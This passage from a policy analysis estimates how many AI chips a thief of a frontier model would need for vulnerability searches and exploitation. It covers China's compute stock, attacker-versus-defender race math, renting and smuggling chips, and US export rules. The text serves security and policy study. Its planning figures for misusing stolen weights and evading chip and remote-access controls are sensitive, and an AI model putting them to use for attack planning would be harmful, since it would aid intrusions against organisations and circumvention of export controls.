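| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
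| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A separate estimate for ChinaTalk, based on how much computing China's models seem to need, came to nearly the same total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips through 2025, which it says would be about a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million without the rented chips.

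China's stock has probably grown since. By October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. If that was the total at the end of 2025 and it then grew 2.6-fold a year, the pace reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, China's 10% share would have been a little over 4 million by October. This is a rough extrapolation.

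H100-equivalents also understate China's capacity to run models. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power but very fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet according to ChinaTalk an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, the total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. On the other hand, some chips have worn out, and nobody outside China knows how well the Chinese-made ones perform.

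Even with 2.8 million chips, the thousand searches would take about 0.03% of them and the thousand scanning staff 0.8%. If efficiency were ten times lower, and with no correction for the developer's margin, the shares would be 0.3% and 8%. A government could run the searches without causing a noticeable shortage for anyone else, but taking 8% of the chips for scanning would be noticeable, since companies like Zhipu already turn customers away.

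A state would run severely short of chips if it wanted everyone to have the model. Giving each of 100,000 programmers a scanner that runs continuously at Tenable's maximum rate would take 2.3 million chips, over 80% of the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. This widespread use is the ecosystem that Heim describes, and it includes defence. A state short of chips could still search a thousand foreign programs for flaws, but it would have trouble checking all of its own software as often as a better-supplied rival could.

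### Deadlines

A deadline can leave a thief short of chips even when the amount of work is small. Finishing a search in one day that would take one node six weeks requires 42 nodes, or 336 chips. If efficiency falls tenfold, it requires 3,360 chips, more than the small state has.

A thief who can rent compute pays no more to finish sooner, because 42 nodes for one day cost the same $20,000 as one node for six weeks, if 42 nodes are available. A thief who has to own the hardware, because of export controls or fear of discovery, would need all 42 nodes to finish in one day and might then leave most of them idle. However many nodes the thief has, the search takes at least as long as its longest run.

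One deadline for an attacker is when victims install a patch. A $2,000 exploit for a known Windows flaw takes about 100 node-hours, so the criminal group's four nodes could do the computing in about a day, or in ten days at a tenth of the efficiency. WannaCry spread widely 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. If victims are that slow to update, even an inefficient group has time, but it would be too late against an organisation that installs patches within a week.

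With an unknown flaw, the deadline is the day somebody else finds it. Suppose attackers and defenders look for the same flaws with the same model, each run has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defenders fix each one immediately. Then:

**chance that the attacker finds a flaw first = attacker's compute ÷ (attacker's compute + defenders' compute)**

If the defenders have ten times as much compute as the attacker, the attacker finds 9% of the flaws first, or about 90 out of a thousand, which is plenty for most purposes. If the defenders have a thousand times as much, the attacker can expect to find about one first. So Kidd may be right that the state with the most chips would have the advantage, but the other side could still do a great deal of damage. A small group would find far fewer flaws first than a state would.

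The formula assumes that chance decides who finds each flaw. If both sides use the same model and tend to find the same flaws in the same order, the faster side could reach nearly all of them first. A slower attacker would then do better searching software that the defenders have neglected. Slow repairs also help the attacker, who can still use flaws that defenders have found but not fixed.

The stolen model's lead over free models is also temporary, and in cyber ability it has recently been six to seven months. In six months, the group with four nodes could complete about 17 searches at the developer's efficiency, but fewer than two at a tenth of that efficiency. The small state could complete about 550 searches at the developer's efficiency and about 55 at a tenth of it. After that, rivals without the stolen model could probably run many of the same searches.

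Copying can shorten the lead. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that a White House adviser accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection. Fedasiuk thinks that copying explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington believe, and that ending it would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. Either way, a thief who takes a year to get a stolen model running well has probably lost most of the model's advantage.

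### Staff, testing and access to targets

A large campaign can run short of experts as well as chips. If each of the thousand searches produced 40 findings, there would be 40,000 to check. At half a day and $500 each, that would take about 90 experts a full year and cost $20 million, as much as the searches themselves.

The model could instead try to exploit each finding itself. At about $250 per attempt, which is what a run on the Windows kernel cost, this would add $10 million and raise the total from about 900 chips to about 1,400. A chip shortage therefore matters more to an attacker who also lacks skilled people. A state with a large hacking agency and few chips may do better to have experts choose the targets and discard weak findings early.

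Testing also needs ordinary computers, which accounted for most of the teams' spending in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Controls on AI chips do not affect these computers, and most groups could easily buy or rent them.

Attackers also need something to test on. They can download open-source software like OpenBSD for free, but the software that runs a power station or a bank's internal systems may be hard to obtain, and some attacks require the equipment itself. If the attacker has the compiled program but not its source code, the model has to do more analysis, which probably increases the compute needed for each success.

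A group that finds exploits still has to use them. A criminal group with five members can't break into a thousand companies and negotiate a thousand ransoms at once unless it trusts agents to do much of the work. One search may already give it more opportunities than it can use. For such a group, the 32-chip limit matters less than it would appear from the table.

### Renting chips and buying smuggled ones

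Someone who doesn't own enough chips may be able to rent them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, about 9 million are commercially available to rent. The thousand searches would take about one in 10,000 of those rentable chips.

A thief who rents servers has to put the stolen weights on someone else's machine, and the provider may ask who the customer is or keep records that investigators can use later. Chips can also be scarce, and a thief with a deadline would have to compete with companies for the same servers.

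Smuggling chips avoids the provider but takes longer than renting. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, and even the low end is over 300 times what the thousand searches need. These chips went to China, mostly to wealthy buyers, so a small group elsewhere would more likely rent chips or buy older servers second-hand.

### What chip controls can and cannot do

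US policy on chip exports both loosened and tightened in 2026. In January, the government began reviewing exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. IFP, a US think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March to meet the expected demand. If China received them all, they could support about eleven scanning operations of a thousand people each.

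In November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, tightened the rules on renting compute. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

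The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that many chips could run about 830 of the $20,000 searches in a year. All such customers of a data centre, and of any data centres linked to it, share this limit, so a single customer might get much less. But a campaign of a hundred searches would still fall well below the limit.

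The rule could still have a large effect on China's AI industry. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up over a third of China's compute. Losing all of them would leave about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the thousand searches would then take 0.05% of the total instead of 0.03%.

Stricter enforcement would not change this much. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that firm action against smuggling and remote access, combined with ending H200 licences, would increase US compute in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. If the US total stayed the same, Chinese companies would have half as much compute. A thousand people scanning continuously would use 1.6% of a stock of 1.4 million. Companies that serve millions of customers or use thousands of agents for research would lose far more.

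Controls on memory may be especially effective against large-scale use of agents, because the memory on each chip limits how many long histories a server can hold. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim said that restricting the fast memory in AI chips probably limits running models more than training them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. This would make it harder for China to expand its computing capacity, but China would keep the chips it already has.

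Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are becoming a weaker point of control because of more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. It recommends several layers of control, including over access to running models. For low-volume uses, chips were never a strong point of control, since a few servers are enough.

Controlling access to a developer's service affects a different group, the people who misuse a model through that service. They need no AI chips of their own because the model runs on the developer's chips. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in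 real time and disabled both models for all its customers. An order like this cuts off foreign users immediately but has no effect on a copy of the weights already stolen. For a low-volume use, which needs few chips, preventing the theft does more than limiting the thief's chips afterwards.
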